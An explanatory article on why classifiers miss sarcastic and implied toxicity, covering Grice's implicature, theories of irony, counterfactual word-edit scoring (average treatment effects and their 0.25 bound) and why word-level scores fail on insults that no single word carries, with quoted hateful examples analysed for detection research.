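# Detecting sarcastic and implied toxicity in text from people and language models

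## How can a sentence be offensive when none of its words is?

Toxicity detection is the use of software to find text that is rude, disrespectful or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. News sites and social platforms use it to moderate comments, and AI developers use it to check what their language models write. Text that contains a slur or a swearword is fairly easy to detect. Implied offence is harder, because no single word states it and a reader has to infer it. It can take the form of faint praise, sarcasm, or a question that assumes the other person is guilty. Philosophers and linguists studied how people mean more than they say long before anyone tried to automate toxicity detection, and their work helps explain what information a detector would need.

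### What a speaker means beyond the words

The usual starting point is *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), a lecture in which the British philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words and expects the listener to work out. His first example is a small insult. Someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". Literally, the speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but the likely implicature is that he is the sort of man who might steal.

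Grice explained such leaps by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. His cooperative principle is that each contribution should suit the accepted purpose of the exchange at that point. Four groups of maxims fill this in:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
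- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice used the word "flouting" for breaking a maxim openly. A speaker who flouts a maxim wants the listener to notice and to ask what he could mean if he is still cooperating. A liar, by contrast, breaks the maxim of Quality and hopes that nobody notices.

Grice's best-known case is a letter of recommendation. A teacher writes on behalf of a pupil, Mr X, who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises X's command of English and his regular attendance at tutorials, and there it stops. The reader can reason as follows:

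1. The teacher has praised X's English and attendance and has written nothing about his philosophy.
2. An employer in philosophy needs to know about exactly that, so the letter falls openly short of the maxim of Quantity.
3. The innocent explanations fail. A teacher who did not want to cooperate would not have written at all. He cannot be ignorant, since X is his own pupil, and he knows that the employer wants more than this.
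4. He must therefore have something to convey that he is reluctant to put in writing.
5. The belief that makes sense of the letter is that X is no good at philosophy. The teacher can expect the employer to get this far, and has done nothing to prevent it.

A program that scored the letter word by word would find a compliment. Grice argued that another way of saying the same thing will carry the same implicature, unless the reasoning depends on the manner of expression. A letter saying that X speaks beautiful English and never misses a class would still imply that he is wrong for the job. A speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding something. If the teacher goes on to call X the best philosopher he has taught, the insult disappears, although every word of the original letter is still there. Both facts are a problem for any method that assigns offence to particular words.

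The same reasoning explains why the teacher can deny the insult. What he wrote would be true even if X were brilliant, so he can stand by every sentence and deny that he meant anything more. Often the implied message is also ambiguous. The remark about prison might be about the friend's honesty, but Grice noted that it could equally mean that his colleagues are treacherous. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, describes the general pattern, in which a speaker says something innocuous to convey something risky and, when challenged, claims to have been "just saying" the innocuous part. The denial can work even when everyone present knows it is untrue.

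Deniability does not always hold. Camp argues that speakers are answerable for a hidden message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!* likewise distinguishes plausible denials from merely possible ones. A denial prompts the listener to reconstruct the context of the remark, and some reconstructions are much less convincing than others. Speakers may also not be aiming for deniability. The philosopher Sam Berstler, whose work MIT News described in April 2026, regards it as often a by-product of ordinary face-saving habits. Camp's standard is the practical one for labeling text, because annotators can judge what a reasonable reader would take from a comment but cannot know what its author privately intended.

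The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry lists the main complaints about Grice's theory: the maxims predict implicatures that nobody intends, they can conflict with one another, they often fail to settle on one message, and speakers have goals besides cooperation. The last complaint matters for insults. Grice considered basing the cooperative principle on a kind of contract between speakers, but conceded that quarrels fit the idea badly. Relevance theory, a later rival, replaces the maxims with a single principle of communicative efficiency. These objections weaken Grice's theory as a procedure for computing what someone meant, but they are less damaging to it as a list of what a listener has to know, which is the part that a study of detection needs. They also give a reason to expect that two careful annotators will sometimes agree that a remark is insulting but disagree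 about what the insult is.

### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is saying something one does not mean, often praise, to mock or criticise. Theorists mostly write about verbal irony, the wider category that includes sarcasm. Grice treated verbal irony as a flouting of the maxim of Quality. In his example, a man has betrayed a secret to his friend's business rival, and the friend calls him "a fine friend" in front of people who know about the betrayal. The listeners know the speaker does not believe this, so they look for a related proposition that he might believe, and the most obvious one is the opposite.

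This account doesn't explain why anyone would say the opposite of what they mean, and it fails where there is no opposite. Camp discusses someone who asks a guest who has conspicuously eaten more than his share, "How about another small slice of pizza?" The speaker means the question as a rebuke, which is not the opposite of an offer.

Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that ironic speakers echo a view to mock it. The view may be a particular person's or people's in general, and the speakers distance themselves from it without saying so. On this account, the betrayed man repeats his old opinion of his friend, with contempt for having held it. The pizza question echoes the polite offer a host would make to a better-mannered guest.

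Clark and Gerrig answered in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984) that an ironic speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgment, talking to an audience that does not know better. The real listeners are supposed to recognize the pretence and so discover the speaker's attitude. The betrayed man, for example, pretends to be someone foolish enough to still call the traitor a fine friend.

An echo needs something to echo, while saying the opposite of what one means does not. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, used this difference in a reading comprehension test and concluded that the traditional theory, on which irony simply means its opposite, is inadequate. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some scholars have found the echo and pretence theories indistinguishable and that others have combined them. On either theory,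 the words of a sarcastic sentence are seldom enough to detect the sarcasm, but the theories suggest looking for different evidence. If sarcasm is an echo, a detector should search for the view that the speaker repeats, which may be in an earlier message or may be an expectation that nobody wrote down. If it is pretence, the detector needs facts about the speaker or the subject to recognise that this speaker could not sincerely hold this opinion.

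### Presupposition, stereotype and coded terms

A sentence can also offend, without any reasoning about maxims, through a presupposition, which is something the sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Have you cheated again?", where both "yes" and "no" concede that the person has cheated before. Unlike in the letter of recommendation, deleting one word, "again", removes this implied accusation, though the question is still rude.

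A writer can rely on readers to supply a stereotype, which is a belief about a group. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) quotes a tweet that asks whether someone can tell Chicago's black residents to stop killing each other "before it becomes Detroit". The writer never states that black people are violent, and a reader who didn't know the stereotype or Detroit's reputation would miss most of the point. The tweet also contains a presupposition, in the word "stop", and real examples often mix devices in this way.

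Coded terms are ordinary expressions to which insiders have attached a second meaning. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Readers have to know the code, because they cannot deduce this meaning from the maxims. ElSherief and colleagues point out that such language gives hate groups plausible deniability and lets them evade keyword filters.

### Where the missing information lies

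For detection, the name of the rhetorical device matters less than what a reader must draw on to recognise the offence. Grice listed what a listener uses to work out an implied meaning: the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all this. The words, context and background knowledge vary from case to case, so they can be used to sort implied offence.

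In sentence cases, the offence comes from how the words combine, and the reader needs nothing outside the sentence to see it. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home sweet home". Anyone who knows English will wonder why the reviewer did not write "sang", and will conclude that the singing was dreadful. The insult does not depend on any single word, since it remains if "series" is changed to "sequence" but disappears if the whole phrase is replaced with "sang".

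Conversation cases depend on what came before. "Great argument!" looks like a compliment until one sees the message it answers. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) quotes it from a Wikipedia discussion page, where it was a reply to a user who had just called someone "inherently stupid". The pizza question is also a conversation case, but the scene at the table provides the context instead of an earlier message. Online, a detector usually has only the thread as context.

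In knowledge cases, such as the Chicago tweet and 88, the reader needs facts about the world that appear nowhere in the exchange. Camp gives a political example from 2016, when Donald Trump remarked that Russia had taken Crimea during the administration of "Barack Hussein Obama". The statement was true, but the stress on the middle name falsely implied that sympathy with Islamists had held Obama back. Only listeners who knew what Obama's opponents associated with the name would have understood the implication.

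The boundaries are not sharp. To see the implied criticism in the letter of recommendation, a reader must know that X has applied for a philosophy job, which is context, and also know something about what such letters normally contain. In such mixed cases a detector needs all the missing information, so giving it the whole conversation will not help if it lacks the relevant fact.

### Toxicity and the scoring of classifiers

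Researchers commonly define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Pavlopoulos and colleagues adopt this definition and use "toxic" as an umbrella term for what others call offensive, abusive or hateful language. Implied offence is toxicity that the reader must infer. When it disparages a group, or a person as a member of one, it is implicit hate speech, which ElSherief and colleagues divide into six classes, including irony and stereotypes. They report 3.2% expletives in the hateful part of their Twitter dataset, compared with 69.8% and 73.9% in two older datasets whose compilers had searched for hateful or offensive terms. The gap is partly due to ElSherief and colleagues screening out tweets with listed swearwords and slurs, but their annotators still found thousands of hateful tweets among the rest.

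Offensive words also turn up in harmless text, so a word list will flag some harmless text as well as miss some offensive text. A victim of abuse may quote it when reporting it. Members of a group may use a former slur for themselves with pride, as many gay people do with "queer". Replies that oppose hateful messages, called counterspeech, often repeat the words they object to, as in "Nobody here gets to call refugees vermin." In a related case from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor asked how others might read an emblem and wrote "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Annotators judged this toxic only when they could not see the message it answered.

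A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be toxic. Users must also choose a threshold, the score above which they treat a text as toxic. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which a team at Google released in 2017 as a service that any website could use to score comments. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. Researchers adopted it as a standard measure and used its scores to label data, filter training text and grade language models. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the last day of service will be 31 December 2026, citing the progress of AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

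In a hypothetical example of how researchers grade a classifier, 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and the classifier flags every comment that scores above 0.5.

| Comments | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with an offensive word | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Toxic, implied only | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, here 72 of 90, or 0.80. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, here 72 of 100, or 0.72. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72), or about 0.76, and is high only when both precision and recall are high. Accuracy is a poor guide because most comments are harmless. Annotators for Pavlopoulos and colleagues judged 151 comments toxic in a sample of 10,000 from Wikipedia, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 98.5% accurate.

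The overall figures in the table look fairly good, but the classifier catches only 2 of the 20 implied insults. This failure will barely affect the overall results on a benchmark with few such comments. Lowering the threshold would catch more toxic comments, usually with more false alarms, but it helps with implied offence only if the classifier scores those comments higher than harmless ones. It may be unable to do so when the offence depends on the conversation. A classifier that receives only the words "Great argument!" has to give them the same score whether they are sincere or sarcastic, so changing the threshold can't separate the two.

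## How do counterfactual word edits measure toxicity?

A counterfactual word edit replaces one word of a sentence and leaves the rest unchanged. If a toxicity classifier's score changes, the size of the change shows how much that word contributed. Classifiers often treat the names of social groups as signs of toxicity, and researchers developed this test into a systematic method to correct that fault.

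### Why classifiers penalise the names of groups

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Earlier research had traced the fault to the training data, where "gay" was relatively common in comments that annotators had labelled toxic. Classifiers therefore learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. This correlation is spurious because the word doesn't make a comment toxic.

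Garg and colleagues measured this fault by swapping 50 identity terms for one another in comments and recording the average change in toxicity score. Ideally the score would hardly change, though they pointed out that some swaps should change it. For example, "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", because internet users often use "gay" as an insult but not "straight". Someone therefore has to decide which swaps should make no difference. Garg and colleagues handled this by focusing on comments that annotators had labelled harmless, where they expected fewer of these exceptions.

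Later classifiers still had this fault. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 by swapping 34 words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant groups. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the dominant group's name. Words for Latinos, however, mostly scored slightly lower than the corresponding words for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased of the five.

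A biased classifier does further damage when developers use it to make a language model less toxic, because the model may learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

### From one edit to a score for a word

Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, set out to prevent this by measuring what each word contributes to toxicity, instead of how often it appears in toxic text. Their method needs no list of identity terms and works for any word in a dataset, because a masked language model supplies the replacements. Such models, of which BERT is the best known, learn to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The method has four steps:

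1. Hide, or mask, the word of interest in a sentence.
2. Use the masked language model to predict other words that would fit the gap.
3. Score the original sentence and the new versions with a toxicity classifier, and subtract the average score of the new versions from the original score. The result is the word's treatment effect (TE) in that sentence.
4. Do the same for every sentence in the dataset that contains the word, and average the results. This is the word's average treatment effect (ATE).

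The names come from statistics, where a treatment effect is the difference that a treatment, such as a drug, makes to an outcome. In symbols, for a sentence s that contains the token t:

TE(s, t) = f(s) − E[f(s′)]

ATE(t) = E[TE(s, t)], over all sentences s that contain t

Here f is the classifier's score, s′ is the sentence with t replaced, and E is an average. The first formula averages over the possible replacements, and the second averages over sentences.

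Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a sentence of the form "[group] people are stupid", which Perspective API scored at 0.92.

| Word replaced | Original score | Scores with replacements | Average | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 0.92 | "smart" 0.04, "beautiful" 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| the group's name | 0.92 | another group 0.90, "many" 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Both words occur in a toxic sentence, so a method that only counted occurrences would treat the sentence as evidence that both are toxic. Counterfactual edits attribute nearly all of the toxicity to "stupid".

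Madhavan and colleagues calculated ATEs using three classifiers, which score offensive, abusive and hateful language, and two collections of online comments and posts. Each word therefore has three ATEs, one from each classifier. The highest of the three was 0.11 for "women", 0.07 for "Muslim", 0.05 for "Black", 0.00 for "Hindu", −0.01 for "African" and −0.06 for "Hispanic". A negative ATE means the replacements were, on average, more toxic than the word. The calculation took 45 minutes on one graphics processor and only has to run once, because the results go into a lookup table.

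The result depends on which replacements the masked model predicts. If it had predicted "smart" and "dumb" in the example above, and the version with "dumb" had scored 0.90, the average would have been 0.47 and the effect of "stupid" only 0.45. Madhavan and colleagues checked this dependence by calculating all the ATEs with both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Only 2% of tokens had ATEs that differed by more than 0.2, but 0.2 is nearly twice the ATE of "women", so a word's ATE could change a good deal and still count as stable. The percentage also covers the whole vocabulary, most of which is presumably harmless words that score near zero with either model. It therefore doesn't show how stable the scores are for insults and group names, which are the words that matter here.

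### From words to sentences

Madhavan and colleagues propose two ways of turning the table of ATEs into a score for a whole sentence. One adds up the ATEs of its words and the other takes the highest:

A₁(s) = ATE(t₁) + ATE(t₂) + … + ATE(tₙ)

A∞(s) = the largest of ATE(t₁), ATE(t₂), …, ATE(tₙ)

Suppose the treatment effects in the table above were also the words' ATEs, and "people" and "are" had ATEs of zero. The insult's ATEs would then sum to 0.91, with a maximum of 0.87. Replacing "stupid" with a neutral word would lower both the sum and the maximum to 0.04.

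The sum can be high for a long text even if none of its words is offensive. Twenty-five words with an ATE of 0.04 each add up to 1.0, which is higher than the short insult's score. The maximum avoids this problem but ignores every word except one. Madhavan and colleagues present both scores as Lp norms, a mathematical family that would also allow compromises between them. Strictly, the sum and maximum are Lp norms only if no ATE is negative, because norms use absolute values, and several group names have negative ATEs.

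Looking up numbers in a table is much faster than running a classifier, so the scores are fast enough to use while fine-tuning a language model, which is what Madhavan and colleagues designed them for. But neither score reflects how the words in a sentence combine, and implied offence often depends on that.

### The 0.25 limit

In a follow-up, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, proved that a spurious word's ATE cannot exceed 0.25 under certain assumptions. The proof concerns a very simple classifier. It scores a word by the share of sentences containing it that annotators labelled toxic, and it scores a sentence by its highest-scoring word. There are two assumptions:

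- The replacement word is less toxic than the rest of the sentence, meaning that it scores lower than the highest-scoring word that remains.
- Whenever a sentence with the spurious word is toxic, some other word in it scores higher than the spurious word does.

Let p be the share of sentences containing the spurious word that are toxic, which is also the word's own score. In the toxic sentences, another word determines the score, so replacing the spurious word doesn't change the score. In the harmless sentences, a share of 1 − p, replacing the spurious word can lower the score by at most p. The average drop over all the sentences is therefore at most p × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5.

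For example, if a group's name appeared in 100 sentences and 90 of them were toxic, counting would give the name a score of 0.9, but its ATE could be at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once more than half of the sentences are toxic, this limit falls as the toxic share rises. If a sentence contained only spurious words, the highest of their scores would also be at most 0.25, though the sum could be higher.

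This limit depends only on the second assumption. The first is unnecessary because a more toxic replacement would raise the edited sentence's score and so make the treatment effect smaller. The second is a strong assumption because it requires every toxic sentence that names the group to contain a word that looks more toxic than the name, and implicit hate speech often has no such word.

Madhavan and Wadhawan define the ATE for any classifier, but their proof assumes that a sentence scores as high as its most toxic word. Neural classifiers don't follow that rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. With the classifier that Garg and colleagues described, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "Some people are gay" gives a treatment effect of 0.96. The word's ATE might be much lower, since this is only one replacement in one sentence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. An ATE under 0.25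 also doesn't prove that a word is spurious, because a mildly offensive word could score just as low.

### Tests on the names of groups

Madhavan and Wadhawan also compared the two kinds of score in practice. They trained seven classifiers on each of two datasets and looked at five group names: "African", "Black", "female", "gay" and "Hispanic". For each name they compared the classifier's own score with the ATE calculated from the same classifier. These are the results for two of the names on one dataset, a hate-speech collection compiled by Lei Gao and Ruihong Huang:

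| Classifier | "Black": score | "Black": ATE | "gay": score | "gay": ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.470 | 0.167 |
| Support vector machine | 0.282 | 0.052 | 0.371 | 0.154 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.335 | 0.071 | 0.653 | 0.204 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.510 | 0.047 | 0.657 | 0.107 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 0.000 | 0.059 | 1.000 | 0.197 |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 0.000 | 0.096 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
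| Neural network, 3 layers | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.993 | 0.165 |

With the four conventional classifiers, the ATE was lower than the classifier's score in all 40 comparisons across both datasets. With the neural networks, it was higher in 15 of 30 comparisons, by as much as 0.20 for "African", and lower in only four, three of which were the large drops for "gay" in the table. Madhavan and Wadhawan suggest that the networks may have overfitted the second dataset (memorised their training examples), which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Every ATE in the experiment stayed below 0.25, including those from classifiers that the proof doesn't cover.

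Part of the improvement in the conventional classifiers may come from subtraction alone. An ATE is the difference between two classifier scores, so any default score that the classifier gives to uninformative text cancels out. On the second dataset, gradient boosting gave all five names the same score, 0.269. That looks like a default, and if so, the classifier had no particular bias against these names for the ATE to remove. The drop for "gay" in the table is more convincing evidence of improvement, because the same type of classifier scored "gay" far above "Black" there.

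The experiment also leaves out swearwords and insults. A method that gave every word a low score would pass a test on group names alone, so a more useful test would also measure how far the scores of offensive words fall.

A deeper limitation is that an ATE measures a word's effect on a classifier, which may differ from its effect on readers. Averaging over many sentences can remove the influence of toxic words that happen to appear near a group's name, but not a prejudice that the classifier applies to the name itself, as in "Some people are gay". Garg and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues used almost the same operation to expose such prejudice. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on classifiers with known biases and don't claim to have eliminated the problem. They also note that the method may fail on words missing from the data used to calculate the ATEs.

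### Later work

Later researchers still change an input to see how a classifier or language model responds, but they tend not to give each word a fixed score. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) splits a word's influence on the toxicity label into a direct effect and an indirect effect that works through the context. It estimates the direct effect by running the classifier on the suspect word alone, then subtracts it from the total. The remainder is the word's contribution to the meaning of the sentence, which a single average score would mix with the direct effect.

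Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, rewrote text instead of masking a word. One language model proposes surface patterns that a classifier may be using as shortcuts, and another edits examples to remove them while trying to preserve the meaning. In a dataset of online comments they found ten such patterns, six of which contained identity terms. Classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa assigned a lower probability of toxicity after the patterns were removed. They then used the patterns to retrain part of the BERT classifier, and its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst rose from 59% to 72%. They caution that no edit can hold everything else about a text fixed, and that they often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

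Researchers can also edit words in a language model's prompt. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a", which the language model OLMo continued with toxic text in 24 of 100 runs. Masking "forcing" reduced this to one run, and masking "for" reduced it to none. An inoffensive word can thus have a large effect on what a model writes.

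In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for causes of toxicity inside the model, and cite both CFL and the follow-up as methods that work on a model's output. For each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, they estimate how likely it is that toxicity would appear with the head's signal and disappear without it. They then adjust the heads with the highest estimates, so they don't need to give each word a toxicity score.

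## What do word edits do with offence that no single word carries?

Swapping "stupid" for "smart" can turn an insult into a compliment, and the drop in the classifier's score shows which word was responsible. Implied offence may contain no such word, and word edits can then fail in several ways. Some failures come from how Madhavan and colleagues average and combine treatment effects, and would occur even with a perfect classifier. In others, the edit changes the score too little or in the wrong direction. The examples below are invented unless the text names a source.

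### Averages, maximums and sums

Suppose "brave" occurs in 1,000 sentences of a dataset and has no effect on the toxicity score in 980 of them. In the other 20 it mocks someone, as in "How brave of you to sing in public", and replacing it lowers the score by 0.6. The word's ATE is (20 × 0.6 + 980 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.012. That is a fair summary of "brave" across the dataset, but it is useless for the 20 sentences where the word is an insult, because averaging loses the mockery that the classifier detected in each of them.

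Taking the highest ATE in a sentence as the sentence's score cannot recover offence that no single word carries. Madhavan and Wadhawan state as a lemma that if no word in a sentence has an ATE of c or more, the sentence scores below c. This follows from the definition of the maximum, so it holds however good the classifier is. If every word of a sarcastic remark has an ATE below 0.1, the remark scores below 0.1, even if the classifier that produced the ATEs gave the remark as a whole 0.99. The second half of the lemma is that one word with an ATE of c or more lifts the whole sentence to at least c. "Nobody here gets to call refugees vermin" therefore scores at least as high as "vermin" does.

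Adding up the ATEs works better for words that offend only in combination. Madhavan and colleagues calculated an ATE of 0.11 for "women". Suppose "kitchen" has an ATE of 0.10 and the other words have zero. A threshold of 0.2 on the sum then flags "Women belong in the kitchen" (0.21) but not sentences that contain only one of the two words. It also flags "Two women designed this kitchen", because the sum depends only on which words are present.

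No choice of ATEs or threshold lets a sum handle reversals, where a word that is harmless in one sentence makes another offensive. Four short sentences are enough to prove it:

| | "human" | "vermin" |
|---|---|---|
| "They are ..." | harmless | offensive |
| "They are not ..." | offensive | harmless |

Let h, v and n be the ATEs of "human", "vermin" and "not", and let r be the total for "they" and "are". The two offensive sentences have the combined score

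(r + v) + (r + n + h) = 2r + h + v + n

and the two harmless sentences have the combined score

(r + h) + (r + n + v) = 2r + h + v + n

The totals are equal because both pairs contain exactly the same words. Whatever the scoring, if both offensive sentences score above the threshold t and are flagged, each pair totals more than 2t, so at least one harmless sentence also scores above t and is flagged.

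The other Lp norms fail for the same reason, since each ranks sentences by a sum of powers of the ATEs. The maximum fails for a slightly different reason. If "They are human" stays below the threshold, then "they", "are" and "human" are all below it, so only "not" can put "They are not human" above it, and "not" would then put "They are not vermin" above it too.

Averaging can even cancel the evidence completely. This would happen if a dataset contained only these four sentences, a perfect classifier scored offensive sentences 1 and harmless ones 0, and the masked model swapped "human" and "vermin" for each other and replaced "not" with "all". Each of the three words would then have a treatment effect of +1 in one sentence and −1 in another, so all three ATEs would be zero. In real data, "vermin" would have a high ATE because people use it mostly as an insult, but "not" and "human" would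 probably still have ATEs near zero, and "They are not human" would go undetected.

### Edits that leave the score unchanged

Some insults contain two cues, either of which is enough to convey the mockery. In "Our resident genius, that towering intellect, has locked himself out again", replacing "genius" with "neighbour" leaves the mockery of his intellect, and replacing "intellect" with "figure" leaves the mocking "genius". Each word therefore has a treatment effect of about zero, although replacing both would remove most of the insult. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the same fault, which it calls saturation, in methods that change one input at a time. In its example, a small network has two inputs switched on, and switching off either one alone doesn't change the output.

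Open insults can also be redundant, as in "you stupid idiot". Averaging across sentences helps in that case, because "idiot" is the only insult in many other sentences and gets a high average treatment effect (ATE) from them. Averaging doesn't help with a sarcastic "genius", because the word is mostly sincere elsewhere.

The replacement word can also preserve the sarcasm. In "What a brilliant plan, it only cost us the house", a masked language model might replace "brilliant" with "great", "clever" or "wonderful", which are all just as sarcastic. Grice observed that an implicature usually survives rewording, so a model that supplies near-synonyms will tend to keep the implied meaning.

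A replacement that changes the meaning may have too little weight to affect the average much. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example from sentiment analysis, the task of telling positive from negative text. Their classifier scored "It's also, clearly, great fun" 0.979 for positive sentiment. Replacing the second comma with "not" cut the score to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this replacement moved the weighted average by about 0.001.

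When a sentence is offensive because of something outside it, editing its words can give a misleading result. Replacing "great" with "terrible" in the sarcastic reply "Great argument!" makes the reply openly rude, so its toxicity score would probably rise. "Great" would then get a negative treatment effect, as if it had made the reply politer. Editing the earlier message could reveal the cause if the classifier reads both messages, but a table with one number per word cannot show that "great" is an insult after one message and praise after another. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) treats implicit hate that depends on missing context as a separate category. Its system sends such posts to a module that tries to infer the context, and uses a quick classifier only for posts that are easy to identify.

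Finally, the classifier may miss the offence altogether. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a word's treatment effect cannot exceed the sentence's original score. If a classifier gives an implied insult a score of 0.03, no edit can lower it by more than 0.03.

This happens often with implicit hate speech. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label each of 10,000 Persian tweets, then trained two language models on most of them. The models had an average F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate. On implicit hate, Llama 3 scored 4.4 and Gemma 3 scored 6.2, with recall of 3.7% and 5.0%. Only 7% of the hateful tweets were implicit, so the test set probably held about 40 of them and the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

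One of the tweets they missed ends "what colour rope do you prefer, you British-bred mullahs?" Offering someone a rope is a euphemism for calling for their execution. Bokaei and colleagues note that no token in the tweet is hateful on its own. Replacing "rope" with "scarf" would remove the threat for a reader who knows the euphemism. But Llama 3 had classified the original tweet as harmless, so by that classification there was little or no toxicity for the edit to remove.

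### The 0.25 limit without its assumption

Madhavan and Wadhawan's 0.25 limit assumes a higher-scoring word elsewhere in every toxic sentence, which implied offence usually lacks. An extension of their proof shows what follows. Let p again be the share of the word's sentences that are toxic, and let q be the share that are toxic without containing a higher-scoring word. Replacing the spurious word can now lower the score in those sentences as well as in the harmless ones, still by at most p each time. The limit becomes

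ATE ≤ p × (1 − p + q)

When q = 0, this is the original result. If every toxic sentence is toxic only by implication, q equals p and the limit is p, which can be anything up to 1.

Suppose a group's name appears in 100 tweets, 60 of which imply something hateful without using an insult. Madhavan and Wadhawan's simple classifier gives the name a score of 0.6. If all the other words and replacements score 0.1, each tweet scores 0.6 with the name and 0.1 without it, so the name's ATE is 0.5, twice the supposed limit. A dataset with a lot of implicit hate could therefore bring back the bias against group names that the method was meant to remove.

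If implied offence is rare in the data, q is small and the limit barely changes. But the 0.25 cap on sentences made up entirely of spurious words then protects both harmless sentences that name a group and implied insults built from the same words.

Neither paper lists sarcasm or implicature among its limitations, which is understandable because both aimed to reduce false alarms about group names. But Madhavan and Wadhawan write that their theoretical results extend to any attribute of language, such as formality or sentiment. Their model scores a sentence by its highest-scoring word, so it is a poor fit for any attribute that depends on how words combine.

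### Repairs that stay with the words

The simplest repair is to keep a separate effect for each word in each sentence instead of averaging. Kim and colleagues did this in 2020 to explain classifiers' decisions. They weight each replacement by the probability that BERT gives it and measure the change in log odds, where the odds are the probability of a label divided by the probability of its absence. With their method, words that people had tagged as neutral in film reviews got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when they blanked words out. Applied to toxicity, the method would preserve the effect of "brave" in the 20 mocking sentences. Log odds also magnify small differences. A fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01, for example, roughly halves the odds. That might reveal a small change in the classifier's score for an insult it had missed, but it might equally magnify noise.

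Calculating effects separately for each sentence requires first running the classifier on that sentence, so its score is already available. The edits explain that score but don't improve it. This method is also slower than looking up ATEs in a table.

Editing two words at once deals with redundant cues, so replacing both "genius" and "intellect" would finally make the score drop. Kim and colleagues extend their method to pairs by filling one gap and then choosing a word for the second gap that fits the first. But there are many combinations to try, since a 30-word comment contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) avoids this search by replacing all the important words together and comparing the result with a version that replaces the same number of unimportant words. However, someone must mark the important words beforehand.

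An interaction score goes further and measures what two words do together beyond what each does alone:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Here f is the classifier's score with both cues present, one of them replaced, or both replaced. With a perfect classifier that scores offensive sentences 1 and harmless ones 0, the constructed examples come out as follows:

| Pair of words | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
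|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women", "kitchen" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "genius", "intellect" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "not", "vermin" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A positive value means that the words offend only together, −1 means that either word is enough on its own, and −2 represents the reversal. If a sentence's score were the sum of its words' scores, every interaction would be zero, which restates the earlier proof.

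*InstaSHAP* (2025) traces interaction scores of this kind to a 1999 definition by Grabisch and Roubens, who extended the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The computation needed to check every combination limited the use of these scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 inputs and raises it to about 1,000. It assumes that only a few interactions matter for any one output, and it chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, so that the important combinations can be worked out from the pattern of results.

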